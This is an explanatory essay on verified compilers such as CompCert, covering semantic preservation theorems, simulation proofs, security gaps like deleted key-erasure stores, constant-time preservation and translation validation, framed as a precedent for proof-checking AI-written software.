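# Verified compilers as a precedent for proof-checked software, and the problem of a wrong specification

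## What a verified compiler is and what its proof says

A compiler is a program that translates source code, which people write in a language such as C, into machine code, the elementary instructions that a processor carries out. Most compilers also rework the program so that it runs faster or takes up less memory. Sometimes a compiler reports no error but produces machine code that behaves differently from the source program, which is called *miscompilation*. A *verified compiler* has a machine-checked proof that its output behaves as the source program does.

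Verified compilers are the best-established case of software whose output has to satisfy a proof, so people cite them as a model for checking programs that AI systems write. The proof shows that the compiler's output agrees with formal definitions of the source language and the machine, but it doesn't show that those definitions are right.

### Why a faulty compiler undoes work on the source code

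Even respectable commercial compilers sometimes miscompile programs. *Context and motivations*, an introduction by the team behind CompCert, the best-known verified compiler, cites two surveys. In 1995 the makers of the Nullstone test suite found integer division defects in twelve of the twenty commercial compilers they examined. In 2008 Eide and Regehr tested thirteen production-quality C compilers and found that all of them generated wrong code for *volatile* variables, which programs often use to control hardware devices.

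For everyday software, compiler bugs are mostly an annoyance, since programmers' own bugs far outnumber them. Testers also run the compiled program, so a good test suite has some chance of exposing both kinds. But Leroy warns in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that errors introduced by a compiler are notoriously hard to expose and trace, and a test covers only the inputs somebody thought to try.

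Developers of aircraft or medical software therefore add tools that reason about every possible run of a program. Almost all of these tools work on the source code, but the processor runs the compiler's output. If a tool proves that a C program never reads past the end of an array, and the compiler then miscompiles the program, the proof may not hold for the code that runs. Leroy describes the usual remedy in the safety-critical industry, which is to switch off the compiler's optimisations and have people review the generated assembly code by hand. This takes development time and makes the program slower, and in Leroy's view it still does not fully solve the problem. Proving the compiler correct does, at least for the parts of the compiler that the proof covers, because anything established about the source program then carries over to the code that runs.

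### Semantics, specifications and proof assistants

Proving a compiler correct requires a mathematical definition of "correct". Blazy (2023) observes in *Verified compilation*, a summer-school lecture, that compilers are complicated programs with a rather simple requirement, which is that the generated code must do what the meaning of the source program prescribes. This requirement becomes precise once the source and target languages each have a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what every program in the language does when run. The official C standard and processor reference manuals are written in English prose. A formal semantics restates the relevant parts as definitions from which one can calculate.

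A *specification* is the formal statement of what a proof must show. For a compiler, it consists of the semantics of the source language, the semantics of the machine, and the theorem that relates them.

Proofs about real compilers are long and tedious. CompCert's developers think its proof would fill hundreds of pages on paper and that no mathematician would be willing to check it. They used a *proof assistant*, a program that lets people write definitions and proofs and checks every step. They chose Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. Other proof assistants include Lean, HOL4 and Isabelle.

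A proof assistant is also a large program and may have bugs of its own, so its designers let only a small part of it, the *kernel*, accept proofs. The idea goes back to Robin Milner's Edinburgh LCF, a system of the 1970s. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015) explains that a theorem in Edinburgh LCF is a special type of data, and that only the basic inference rules of the logic can create a value of that type. Users can program any search procedure on top of these rules. A faulty procedure may fail to find a proof, but it cannot turn a falsehood into a theorem as long as the kernel is sound. In Rocq's line of systems, a search procedure instead builds an explicit representation of the proof for the kernel to check. In both designs, the check does not depend on who or what wrote the proof.

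### A compiler for arithmetic

The *Imp* chapter of Software Foundations, the standard Rocq textbook, includes, as an exercise, a compiler small enough to show in full. The version below omits the textbook version's variables because they don't affect the argument.

The source language consists of arithmetic expressions. An expression is either a number or two smaller expressions joined by plus, minus or times. Its semantics is an evaluator, a function that computes the value of any expression:

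```
eval(n)     = n
eval(a + b) = eval(a) + eval(b)
eval(a − b) = eval(a) − eval(b)
eval(a × b) = eval(a) × eval(b)
```

The signs on the left are symbols in a program. Those on the right are operations on numbers.

The target is a stack machine, which keeps a pile of numbers and works only at the top of it, as old HP calculators did. Its instruction `push n` puts the number n on the pile. The instructions `add`, `sub` and `mul` each take the top two numbers off and put back the result. If `x :: s` stands for the stack s with x on top, and likewise for a program p with one more instruction in front, the machine's semantics begins like this:

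```
execute(s, [])                 = s
execute(s, push n :: p)        = execute(n :: s, p)
execute(y :: x :: s, sub :: p) = execute((x − y) :: s, p)
```

`add` and `mul` follow the pattern of `sub`. When the stack holds fewer than two numbers, the machine skips the instruction and goes on.

The compiler turns an expression into a list of instructions, with `++` joining lists end to end:

```
compile(n)     = [push n]
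compile(a + b) = compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [add]
compile(a − b) = compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [sub]
compile(a × b) = compile(a) ++ compile(b) ++ [mul]
```

Software Foundations leaves `execute` and `compile` as exercises, and these are the natural solutions. The textbook's example, (2 × 3) + (3 × (4 − 2)), compiles to nine instructions that leave 12 on the stack.

The correctness theorem is a single equation, which holds for every expression e and every stack:

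```
execute(stack, compile(e)) = eval(e) :: stack
```

In words, running the compiled code puts the value of the expression on top of the stack and leaves the rest of the stack unchanged. Testing cannot establish this for every expression, because there are infinitely many. The proof is by induction on the structure of e. We first show that the equation holds for a plain number, then that it holds for a compound expression whenever it holds for its two parts. Every expression is built from numbers by combining parts finitely many times, so the equation holds for every expression.

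The case of a plain number is immediate: executing `push n` on s gives `n :: s`, and n is `eval(n)`. The compound case needs one lemma, that running the program `p ++ q` is the same as running p and then running q on the resulting stack. (This is why it helps to let the machine skip an impossible instruction. If it halted instead, the lemma would fail for some malformed programs, such as one that starts with `add` on an empty stack.) With the lemma in hand, the code for a − b runs as follows:

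```
at the start        s
after compile(a)    eval(a) :: s
after compile(b)    eval(b) :: eval(a) :: s
after sub           (eval(a) − eval(b)) :: s
```

The last line equals `eval(a − b) :: s` by the evaluator's third equation, as the theorem requires. The second and third lines each use the assumption that the compiler handles the smaller expression correctly. The code for b starts on a stack that already holds the value of a, so the theorem has to cover every stack. If it covered only the empty stack, the assumption would not apply to the code for b.

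Proving a compiler correct is a good way to find mistakes in it. If a programmer wrote `compile(b)` before `compile(a)` in the rule for minus, the last line would contain eval(b) − eval(a), which does not match the evaluator, so no proof would be possible. The same swap in the rule for plus would be harmless, and the proof would only need an extra step showing that the order of addition does not matter.

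### Compiling (3 − 5) + 4

The compiler translates (3 − 5) + 4 into five instructions. Under the textbook's definitions they run like this:

| Instruction | Stack afterwards, top first |
|---|---|
| push 3 | 3 |
| push 5 | 5, 3 |
| sub | 0 |
| push 4 | 4, 0 |
| add | 4 |

The compiled code leaves 4 on the stack, though most readers would expect 2. The textbook's evaluator works over the *natural numbers* (0, 1, 2 and so on), and Rocq's subtraction on natural numbers gives 0 whenever the true result would be negative. So 3 − 5 is 0, and the whole expression evaluates to 4. The theorem holds, and neither the compiler nor the proof contains an error.

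The proof shows that the output agrees with the specification for every expression. It doesn't show that the specification expresses what its author meant, because the intended meaning of minus appears nowhere in the proof. No step above uses any fact about subtraction, so the proof would still hold if another operation on two numbers replaced it in both the evaluator and the machine. McCarthy and Painter (1967), the first people to prove a compiler correct, recognized this about their own result in *Correctness of a Compiler for Arithmetic Expressions*. They assumed that the plus sign stood for the same operation in the source language and in the machine, and remarked that their theorem depended on no property of that operation, not even that a + b equals b + a.

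The proof succeeds here because the evaluator and the machine share the odd definition. If the evaluator used natural numbers and the machine used ordinary integers, they would give different results for 3 − 5 and the proof would fail. A proof can therefore expose a bad definition that only one side has. This is some reassurance about real compilers, whose developers take the semantics of C and the semantics of the processor from separate documents. But a failed proof does not show which side is wrong. A developer could make it succeed by having the compiler emit extra instructions that replace every negative result with zero, and the verified output would then reproduce the mistake in the source semantics.

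Other teaching materials define subtraction differently from the textbook, and no single definition is the correct one. *Three program processors for arithmetic expressions*, a set of course notes that also uses natural numbers, treats 2 − 3 as an error and has the evaluator return an underflow message. Leroy's *Module Compil*, a later teaching compiler, uses integers, so (3 − 5) + 4 evaluates to 2. Its machine has no subtract instruction, so the compiled code adds the opposite of the second number, and the correctness proof for that step does depend on the arithmetic fact that a + (−b) equals a − b. All three languages are reasonable, and a compiler for any of them could be verified, whether its compiled code returns 4, reports an error or returns 2 for (3 − 5) + 4.

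Comments and accompanying prose are a poor guide to which language has been formalized. In *Module Compiler*, from an earlier version of the teaching compiler, Leroy declares an instruction that takes a natural number, but his comment beside it says it pushes an "integer". In *Introduction to Rocq*, Azevedo de Amorim (2026) tells students that arithmetic is over natural numbers and, three sentences later, that the program's variables map to integers. This is harmless in a classroom, but the kernel ignores comments, and a reviewer who relied on them would wrongly conclude that 3 − 5 is −2.

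### From 1967 to CompCert

McCarthy and Painter's source language had constants, variables and addition. Their target machine had one working register (the accumulator) and four instructions, none of them a jump. Later accounts, including Leroy's, call it a stack machine. They hoped that computers would one day check such proofs, and the first attempt soon followed in Milner and Weyhrauch's "Proving compiler correctness in a mechanized logic", published in *Machine Intelligence 7*, edited by Meltzer and Michie (1972). Leroy dates the mechanical verification of a compiler to that paper. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, is more guarded and writes that Weyhrauch "worked on" a proof for a simple imperative language with a stack-based target, using Stanford LCF, the forerunner of Milner's Edinburgh system.

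For decades afterwards, researchers verified compilers for toy languages, or single optimisations. Paulson (2025) recalls in *50 years of proof assistants* that even specifying a programming language, a target machine and a compiler in full had seemed impossible, let alone proving anything about them. CompCert, which Leroy and colleagues developed in the 2000s, was the first verified compiler that could be called *realistic*. By this Leroy means that it translates a large subset of C, a language commonly used for critical embedded software, into code for a commonly used processor, and that the code is fast and compact enough for production. The early version compiles a program in fourteen passes through eight intermediate languages. CompCert's theorem resembles the one for arithmetic, with a program's observable behaviour in place of a number on a stack.

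In *Compiling a 50-Year Journey*, Hutton and Bahr (2017) started with only an evaluator, some assumptions about registers and the equation that a correct compiler must satisfy. From these they calculated the compiler and the machine's instructions step by step, and they checked the calculations in Coq. The result was essentially McCarthy and Painter's 1967 compiler. When code is derived from a specification in this way, any mistake in the specification carries over into the code.

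### The sense in which this is a precedent

Verified compilers can be called a precedent for proof-checked software. For such software, developers state formally what it must do, they or their tools produce a proof that it does so, and a small program checks whether the proof is valid. The software is released only if the proof passes this check.

By Leroy's definition, a verified compiler given a source program either reports an error or produces code with the required property. Leroy notes that a compiler that rejected every program would therefore count as verified, although it would be useless. Developers have to find out how many programs a compiler accepts by ordinary testing. The proof shows that the compiler never silently produces wrong code, where "wrong" means in conflict with the specification.

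Proofs are appealing for AI-written software because nobody has to trust the author of the code, or even read the code. Somebody still has to read the theorem statement and every definition it uses. CompCert's developers had spent years with their definitions by the time they finished the proof, but a person who receives a program and its proof from an AI system may be seeing the definitions for the first time.

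## The theorem: what must stay the same between source and output

For the arithmetic compiler, correctness meant that two numbers were equal. A C program can read input, print, crash or run forever, and C often leaves the compiler some choice about what the program does. CompCert's theorem therefore compares sets of possible behaviours. For a source program S and compiled code C, it guarantees the following:

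```
if    compile(S) = OK(C)
and   S is safe
then  for every behaviour B:  C ⇓ B  implies  S ⇓ B
```

`S ⇓ B` means that program S can run with observable behaviour B. A program is *safe* if none of its possible runs contains *undefined behaviour*, an action to which the language gives no meaning, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. *Semantic preservation* means that if the compiler accepts a safe program, then anything the compiled code does is something the source program could have done.

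### What each clause is for

The *observable behaviour* of a program is what somebody outside it can notice. *Formally verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2016) distinguishes four kinds. A program may finish normally, stop on an error, run forever while exchanging input and output, or run forever in silence. A behaviour also includes the *trace*, the list of input and output operations in order. The trace includes reads and writes of volatile variables and calls to operating-system services, such as printing a character. It omits the values of ordinary variables, so the compiler may rearrange internal calculations.

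The implication runs only from C to S, because requiring a compiler to keep exactly the same set of behaviours would be too strict. In an example of Leroy's, three functions a, b and c each print their own letter and return a number, and a program computes a() + b() + c(). The C standard lets the compiler call them in any order, so the program has six valid outputs, from abc to cba. A correct compiler can produce machine code that prints only one of the six.

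The safety premise is there because compilers optimise on the assumption that undefined behaviour never happens. Take these two lines:

```
int x = *p;
if (p == NULL) return ERROR;
```

The first line reads the memory that p points to. If p is the null pointer, this read is undefined behaviour, so the compiler may treat the test on the second line as redundant and delete it. A programmer who put the lines in the wrong order then loses the check. Other cases are harmless. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may delete the division, and the compiled code runs without the source program's error.

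CompCert's developers actually proved a little more than the statement above:

```
if    compile(S) = OK(C)  and  C ⇓ B
then  S ⇓ B′  for some B′ that B improves on
```

B *improves on* B′ if the two are equal, or if B′ ends in undefined behaviour and B begins with the trace B′ produces before that point. If a program prints a letter and then divides by zero, the compiled code must also print the letter, but may then do anything. (Read strictly, the C standard does not require the letter to be printed.) When S is safe, no B′ ends in undefined behaviour, so B equals B′ and the simpler statement follows. When S is unsafe, the guarantee stops at the error, so it does not cover what an attacker makes the program do after a buffer overflow.

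The formal semantics determines which programs are safe. The C standard leaves the result of signed integer overflow undefined, and some compilers use this to delete checks programmers wrote to detect overflow. CompCert's semantics gives overflow a definite result, so the theorem guarantees that such a check keeps its effect in the compiled program. C experts disagree about many cases of this kind.

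### Compilers that satisfy the theorem and are useless

The first premise, `compile(S) = OK(C)`, excuses the compiler whenever it reports an error, which is why a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified. Ruling that out takes a separate *totality theorem*:

```
for every S in the supported language, there is a C with compile(S) = OK(C)
```

*A formally verified compiler back-end* (Leroy, 2009) models the compiler as a total function, but only in the sense that it always returns an answer, which can be `Error`. A totality theorem in the stronger sense, that compilation succeeds, would have been hard to prove for the CompCert of that time. Its register allocator used unproved code to assign variables to registers, then checked the assignment and aborted the compilation if the check failed. Ruling out that failure would have required proofs about the unproved code. The AI-written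 compiler Axon does have a totality theorem.

Even a total compiler can satisfy semantic preservation vacuously. If a mistake in the source semantics made every program unsafe, the second premise would never hold, and any compiler would satisfy the theorem. A similar problem can arise on the target side, and two of Leroy's papers avoid it in different ways. In *A formally verified compiler back-end*, a program that goes wrong has no behaviour, so "every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S" is trivially true of code that always crashes. Leroy therefore adds a clause that C must have at least one behaviour. *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* counts going wrong as a behaviour, so it doesn't need the clause. Both versions are sound. But combining the first paper's definition of behaviour with the second paper's theorem would produce a statement that holds even for a compiler that emits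 only crashing code, and the proof assistant would accept the proof.

### Simulation

The theorem covers every program and every run, including runs that never end. To prove it, CompCert's developers describe each language as a set of states and steps. A state records the current place in the program and the contents of variables and memory. A step leads from one state to the next and either adds an event to the trace or is silent.

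A *simulation proof* starts from a relation between states of the source program and states of the compiled program. The developers show that the two programs start in related states. Then they show that whenever the source program takes a step, the compiled program can move from its related state to one related to the source program's new state, producing the same events. They also show that if the source program has finished, the compiled program must have finished with the same exit code. Applying the step argument repeatedly shows that the two programs match over the whole run.

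Most of the work lies in finding the right relation. Register allocation is a good example. A source program may use any number of variables, while a processor has a fixed number of registers, so the compiler makes variables share. Here three variables share one register:

```
source            compiled
t = read()        r = read()
u = t + 1         r = r + 1
v = u × 2         r = r × 2
print(v)          print(r)
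```

If the user types 5, the two programs run like this:

| After line | Source variables | Still needed | Register r | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | t = 5 | t | 5 | input 5 |
| 2 | t = 5, u = 6 | u | 6 | none |
| 3 | t = 5, u = 6, v = 12 | v | 12 | none |
| 4 | t = 5, u = 6, v = 12 | none | 12 | output 12 |

Leroy's relation between two states requires a variable to have the same value as its register only if the variable is *live*. A variable is live when the program may still read its current value. Before line 2, t is live and equals r. The line sets u to t + 1 and r to r + 1, so u equals r afterwards. At that point t is 5 and r is 6, which would break a relation that covered every variable, but Leroy's still holds because nothing reads t again. The argument never uses the number 5, so it holds for every input. Leroy found that the textbook rules for deciding which variables may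 share a register are exactly the minimal conditions that preserve this relation.

In this example each source step corresponds to one target step. Many passes delete or add steps, so the developers need a looser rule that lets any number of target steps, including zero, match a source step. Allowing zero creates a problem with programs that run forever. Suppose a faulty compiler translates an endless empty loop into code that gets stuck at once. Every step of the loop is silent, so zero steps of the stuck code match it, and the rule holds even though only the source program runs forever. Leroy calls this infinite stuttering. He fixes it by attaching a measure to each source state, for example a natural number, that must decrease whenever the source program takes a step and the compiled program does not. A natural number cannot decrease forever, so the compiled program must eventually take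 a step. For a pass that deletes instructions with no effect, the measure can be the number of them left before the next instruction that has an effect. An endless loop of such instructions has no finite count, so the proof fails if the pass deletes the whole loop.

### Reversing the direction

Matching source steps with target steps gives a *forward simulation*, which shows that the compiled code can do what the source program does. The theorem needs the converse, that the compiled code does nothing else. If the source program prints `a` and the compiled code prints either `a` or `b`, a forward simulation exists because the compiled code can print `a`, even though it can also print `b`.

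A *backward simulation* matches each target step with source steps, which would prove the theorem directly, but it is awkward to construct. For example, entering a function may be a single step in the C semantics, while the machine code moves the arguments into the right registers, jumps, reserves space on the stack, and saves the return address and some registers. Halfway through this sequence, the machine is in a state that matches no state of the source program.

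Developers can avoid this work if the target language is deterministic. Suppose S is safe and has behaviour B. By forward simulation, C also has behaviour B. Since C is deterministic, B is its only behaviour. So every behaviour of C is a behaviour of S, as the theorem requires. Determinism is easy to prove for single-threaded machine code, because the registers and memory determine what the next instruction does.

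Programs that read input need a more careful version, because the same state can lead to different next states depending on the input. Leroy requires the target to be *determinate*, meaning that two possible steps from one state differ only in the input they receive. The source language must be *receptive*: if a program can take a step on one input value, it can take a step on any other. Otherwise the compiled code might receive an input for which the source program had no matching step. Leroy credits Ševčík and colleagues with the general theorem that turns a forward simulation into a backward one under these conditions.

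The reversal does not help where the compiler makes a choice. The program a() + b() + c() has six behaviours. Its compiled code has one and cannot match all six, so no forward simulation exists. CompCert's developers therefore use a backward simulation for the choice of evaluation order and forward simulations for the rest of the compiler.

### Joining the passes

A compiler that works in passes needs one proof per pass. If the first pass turns S into an intermediate program I, and the second turns I into C, then for a safe S the two theorems combine:

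```
behaviours of C  ⊆  behaviours of I  ⊆  behaviours of S
```

The second pass's theorem applies only if I is safe. I is safe because every behaviour of I is also a behaviour of S, and no behaviour of S goes wrong. If either pass reports an error, the combined compiler reports it too. The same argument extends to any number of passes.

In *Module Compiler*, the top-level file of CompCert's proof, Leroy chains twenty-one forward simulations, one for each pass (a pass that renumbers program points runs twice). He turns the combined result into a backward simulation once, at the end, and then adds the step for evaluation order. If a user switches off an optional optimisation, the proof uses the trivial simulation of a program by itself for that pass. A companion theorem covers programs in several source files, which CompCert compiles separately before they are linked.

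The intermediate languages do not appear in the final theorem. A mistake in the semantics of one of them can make the proof harder or impossible, but it cannot make a finished theorem false, because the passes on either side must both be proved correct against those semantics. By Leroy's 2016 figures, understanding the theorem requires reading about 2,500 lines for the semantics of C, 400 for assembly and 4,500 for supporting definitions such as machine integers and memory. Leroy notes that the reader can ignore the roughly 10,000 lines of compilation algorithms, and that developers can add an optimisation without changing the theorem's statement.

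### Carrying a property from the source to the output

People mostly want semantic preservation because it helps show that the program on the processor does its job. Let Σ be the set of behaviours that the program's developers consider acceptable, and suppose a verification tool has shown that the source program S is safe and that all its behaviours are in Σ. By the theorem, every behaviour of the compiled code is also a behaviour of S, so it is in Σ. This reasoning holds for any Σ, so one proof of the compiler serves every application.

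One could instead prove directly that the compiler preserves a particular specification Σ. Leroy imagines a specification that requires a program to print a prime number, a source program that prints 7 and compiled code that prints 11. The compiled code meets the specification but doesn't behave like the source program. A compiler that only had to preserve Σ would have more freedom to optimise, but its developers might have to redo the proof whenever Σ changed.

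The CompCert manual omits the requirement that S be safe, and states the corollary for any set Σ of acceptable behaviours. CompCert's *Module Complements* proves the corollary only on the condition that Σ contains no behaviour that goes wrong, and gives a counterexample to show why the condition is needed. A source program that always hits undefined behaviour satisfies the specification "this program goes wrong", but the compiled code might not. Nobody would want that specification, so the omission does no practical harm, but the manual's statement is slightly false. *Module Complements* also proves a useful guarantee that doesn't need the condition. If every run of the source program begins with a certain trace, so does every run of the compiled code, even if the program goes wrong later.

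### Erasing a secret key

The theorem's guarantee depends on what counts as observable. CompCert's developers follow the C standard and leave out execution time and memory consumption. The semantics of the 2009 back-end assumed infinite memory, so a compiled program could have run out of stack space without contradicting the theorem. Developers of flight software care about time and memory, so they need other evidence for them. Leroy's survey of avionics tools, for example, covers a separate analyser that calculates time bounds from the executable.

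The consequences for security are less obvious. Consider a function that uses a secret key and erases it before the program exits:

```
void send_encrypted() {
    int key = read_key();
    ...                     /* encrypt and send the message */
    key = 0;                /* erase the key */
}
```

No later statement reads `key`, so the last assignment is a *dead store*, and an optimiser may delete it to save time. This is correct under the theorem because the program reads the same input, sends the same message and ends in the same way with or without the assignment. The simulation proof works for the same reason as in register allocation: the relation between states concerns only live variables, and the key is not live after its last use. CompCert's register allocation pass, as Leroy describes it, replaces an arithmetic instruction or a copy with a no-op when nothing will read the result.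 If the assignment is deleted, the key may stay in memory, where an attacker can find it through a bug elsewhere in the program or in a memory dump.

*The Correctness-Security Gap in Compiler Optimization* (D'Silva, Payer and Song, 2015) gives an example of this kind, which GCC, a widely used C compiler, handles this way when optimisation is on. The paper describes long arguments on the GCC and Linux mailing lists about whether this is a compiler bug. *Silent Bugs Matter* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2023), a study of security bugs that correct compilers introduce, found the same disagreement. Compiler developers expect users to know the language specification in detail, while users assume that their code is secure as written. GCC is right according to the specification, but the programmer's intention was clear, and the 2023 C standard added a library function for it, `memset_explicit`, which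 erases memory in a way that the compiler may not optimise away.

Declaring the variable volatile helps somewhat, because writes to volatile variables belong in the trace and a correct compiler must keep them. But the write clears only the variable itself, and copies of the key may remain in registers or elsewhere on the stack. D'Silva and colleagues add that programmers often misuse volatile, and that it does not solve the problems caused by many of the optimisations they examined.

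Their other examples involve equally ordinary optimisations, of kinds that researchers had formally proved correct. In one, a program loads a secret only if it is running with special privileges. The compiler treats this as the usual case, so it loads the secret first and replaces it with zero if the privileges are missing. In another, the two branches of a test on a secret do the same amount of arithmetic, so that their timing reveals nothing. One branch calculates 2 × 15 + 3 three times. The compiler reduces this to a single calculation, which makes that branch faster and lets somebody with a good enough clock tell which branch ran.

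To find out why the proofs miss this, D'Silva and colleagues state explicitly what an attacker can observe and describe correctness as a game. An analyst picks a run of the compiled code up to a point where the attacker can look, and the compiler writer must answer with a run of the source program that looks the same. Their example is a small function that sets x to a + 1, never uses x, and returns a + 1. If the attacker sees only arguments and results, the compiler writer can always answer, even when the compiler deletes x. If the attacker also sees what remains on the stack after the function returns, deleting x makes the compiler writer lose, because the source program leaves a value there and the compiled code does not. The proof method is the same in both cases, so D'Silva and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the model of the machine.

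Their test is too strict to serve as a definition of security. In the example with x, the analyst wins even though the compiled code leaves less behind than the source program. A better test is whether an optimisation reveals anything new. Deng and Namjoshi (2016) showed that a checker can decide in polynomial time whether a given removal of dead stores is correct. Deciding whether it introduces a new leak is PSPACE-hard for programs with finitely many states, so it can take far too long in practice, and no algorithm can decide it for programs in general. They therefore designed a cautious version of the optimisation, which sometimes keeps a store it could have removed, and proved that it is secure.

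### Preserving constant-time execution

Cryptographers have made the most progress with timing. Their usual defence is to write code whose branches and memory addresses do not depend on secrets. They call such code *constant-time*, although its running time may vary with public data such as the length of a message. Compilers can break this property. *Preservation of Speculative Constant-Time by Compilation* (Arranz Olmos, Barthe and colleagues, 2025) cites Scott's report that Clang, another widely used C compiler, introduced branches into code from the cryptographic code generator Fiat-Crypto when compiling it for a 64-bit RISC-V processor.

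The corollary about Σ does not cover constant-time, even if one adds branches and addresses to the trace, because constant-time is a property of pairs of runs. Two runs that differ only in their secrets must look the same to an attacker, so one cannot judge a single run on its own. The property would carry over if a compiler kept all branches and addresses unchanged. But optimisations remove memory accesses and tests, so a proof has to show that what the compiler removes doesn't depend on the secrets.

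Barthe, Grégoire and Laporte (2018), in *Secure compilation of side-channel countermeasures*, developed a simulation method that follows two source runs and two target runs at once, and they applied it to a small language. Barthe, Blazy and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of a Constant-Time Preserving C Compiler*, then asked whether CompCert preserves constant-time. Version 3.4 did not. The x86 processor has no instruction that converts an unsigned 32-bit integer to a floating-point number, so CompCert used the signed conversion and treated large numbers separately:

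```
if (x < 2^31)  return signed_to_float(x);
else           return 2^31 + signed_to_float(x − 2^31);
```

If x is secret, the branch reveals whether it is at least 2^31. The source program contained no branch, and CompCert's original theorem has no objection to the new one. Barthe and colleagues replaced it with a conditional move, an instruction that selects one of two values without branching:

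```
a = select(x < 2^31,  0,  −2^31)
b = select(x < 2^31,  x,  x − 2^31)
return signed_to_float(b) − signed_to_float(a)
```

Comparisons of 64-bit integers on 32-bit processors had a similar problem, and a similar change fixed it. With these changes, Barthe and colleagues proved that if a safe program in Clight, a large deterministic subset of C, is constant-time, then so is the x86 assembly code that the compiler produces from it. Their proof covers seventeen passes. Six of them leave the sequence of branches and addresses unchanged, so the existing simulation proofs needed little work. Five erase parts of that sequence, and the team showed that what each pass erases depends only on the position in the program. Only one pass needed the full method with four runs, which the team disliked using.

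The proof made the formal development 14% larger and took about half a person-year, compared with six person-years for CompCert itself. Programs ran 1.45% slower on average than with the unmodified compiler. The added work and slowdown are small for a new guarantee, but the guarantee has gaps. The proof does not cover two of CompCert's passes, and the modified compiler does not support switch statements or functions that return structures, features its authors consider unimportant for cryptographic code.

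The new theorem also has its own list of observations: the outcomes of branches, the addresses of memory accesses and the addresses of called functions. An instruction that takes longer for some operands than for others would leak information that is not on the list. The list also omits the contents of memory after a function returns, so the compiler with this security proof may still delete the line that erases the key. Barthe and colleagues acknowledge that no single definition of secure compilation fits every purpose. A follow-up paper, *Secure Compilation of Constant-Resource Programs* (Barthe, Blazy and colleagues, 2021), uses a more general property that lets one choose what counts as a leak, with constant-time as one instance.

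Modern processors have since made the list longer. A processor often guesses which way a branch will go and runs ahead. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but by then it may have accessed memory at an address that depends on a secret, and an attacker can detect this. The ordinary constant-time property does not cover these discarded steps. Arranz Olmos and colleagues study a stronger property that does. They used Coq to prove that a small compiler preserves it. The compiler's passes are modelled on critical ones in the compiler for Jasmin, a language for fast cryptographic code. They also had to patch the tool that checks Jasmin source programs for the stronger property, and they report that all existing cryptographic code in Jasmin can be fixed with minimal impact.

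## Two ways to make output depend on a proof

A simulation proof is a proof about the compiler's own code. For some passes this proof is hard because the algorithm is intricate, even though a correct result is easy to recognise. Developers can then leave the algorithm unproved and compare its output with its input every time the compiler runs, which is called *translation validation*. *Validating Register Allocation and Spilling* (Rideau and Leroy, 2010) traces the idea to Samet's 1975 doctoral thesis and credits Pnueli and colleagues with rediscovering it in the late 1990s.

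### A theorem about the compiler or about the checker

In the first design, developers prove a compiler, or one of its passes, correct once for all inputs. If "C preserves S" stands for semantic preservation, their theorem is:

```
for all S and C:   if compile(S) = OK(C)   then C preserves S
```

In the second design, an untrusted program proposes C and a *checker* compares it with S. The developers prove a theorem about the checker instead:

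```
for all S and C:   if check(S, C) = true   then C preserves S
```

This theorem doesn't mention the compiler, so C may come from anywhere, even from a program full of bugs. Leroy shows that an unverified compiler and a verified checker together make a verified compiler:

```
compile′(S) =  if compile(S) = OK(C) and check(S, C) = true
               then OK(C)
               else Error
```

The new function returns code only if the checker returns true, in which case the checker's theorem guarantees that the code preserves S. This guarantee is as strong as in the first design. It depends on the checker being proved correct, since a faulty checker could accept wrong code.

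If the checker returns false, the theorem doesn't apply. The code may be wrong, or it may be right in a way the checker can't confirm. Some wrong rejections are unavoidable, because no algorithm can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave alike. In practice, a checker only has to recognise the correct outputs that its optimiser is likely to produce.

Leroy finds the second design attractive when the checker is smaller and simpler than the code it checks. Instruction scheduling, which reorders instructions so that the processor waits less, suits this design well. *Optimizations and security in the CompCert verified compiler* (Monniaux, 2023) describes a variant of CompCert whose scheduler has no proof. A verified checker executes the original and reordered instructions on symbols instead of numbers and compares the results. Suppose the scheduler swaps `x = a + b` and `y = c ×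 d`. In either order, x ends up as a + b and y as c × d, so the swap is safe. If the second instruction were `y = x × d`, swapping would make y depend on the old value of x, and the symbolic results would differ.

### CompCert's register allocation

The simulation proof for register allocation requires every live variable to have the same value as its register. CompCert therefore works out which variables are live at each point and builds an *interference graph*, in which an edge joins two variables that must not share a register, typically because both are live at the same time. CompCert's developers proved directly that the graph contains all the edges it needs.

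The compiler then has to choose the registers. This amounts to colouring the graph, with one colour for each register and different colours for variables joined by an edge. Graph colouring is NP-complete, so compilers use heuristics that work well on most programs but are complicated. It is easy to check a finished colouring, though, by looking at each edge once. In the 2009 version of CompCert, a colouring algorithm written in OCaml without a proof proposes an assignment, and a checker written and proved correct in Coq tests three conditions:

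1. Variables joined by an edge have different registers.
2. No variable has a register that is off limits to it. For example, a variable that the program needs after a function call can't stay in a register that the called function may overwrite.
3. Each variable has a register of the right kind, integer or floating-point.

Here is a program with three integer variables, for a processor with two integer registers, r1 and r2. In the second column, a and c are in r1 and b is in r2. In the third, a and b are in r1 and c is in r2.

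```
source          accepted         rejected
a = read()      r1 = read()      r1 = read()
b = a + 1       r2 = r1 + 1      r1 = r1 + 1
c = a × b       r1 = r1 × r2     r2 = r1 × r1
print(c)        print(r1)        print(r2)
```

The third line of the source uses both a and b, so an edge joins them. By the time c gets its value, the program no longer needs a or b, so c may share a register with either. If the user types 7, the source program prints 56, and so does the accepted version. The rejected version prints 64, because its second line overwrites a. The checker returns false without running the code, because the edge between a and b has r1 on both ends. If c were a floating-point variable, the assignment in the second column would also fail, because it would violate the third condition.

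The check can be too strict. If the second line were `b = a × 1`, the two variables would always be equal and could safely share r1, but the graph would still have an edge between them. This does little harm here, because the colouring algorithm works from the same graph and is designed never to give the same register to two variables joined by an edge. Leroy therefore treats a failed check as a sign of a bug in the colouring code.

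### Checking the whole pass

Sometimes no colouring exists. A blog post from Gallium, a research team at the French institute INRIA, gives a short program with three variables. At most two are live at any point, but every pair conflicts at some point, so two registers are not enough. The compiler then has to *spill*, which means keeping a variable in memory and loading it into a register when needed.

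CompCert originally had a simple spilling method, which stored a spilled variable after every assignment and reloaded it before every use. This was adequate for the PowerPC, which has many registers, but the x86 has few and needs something better. Rideau and Leroy thought proving the better methods correct would be daunting, so they wrote a checker for the whole allocation pass. An unproved allocator may now rewrite the program freely, as long as it only replaces variables with registers or memory slots, adds instructions that move values, and deletes copies and unused calculations.

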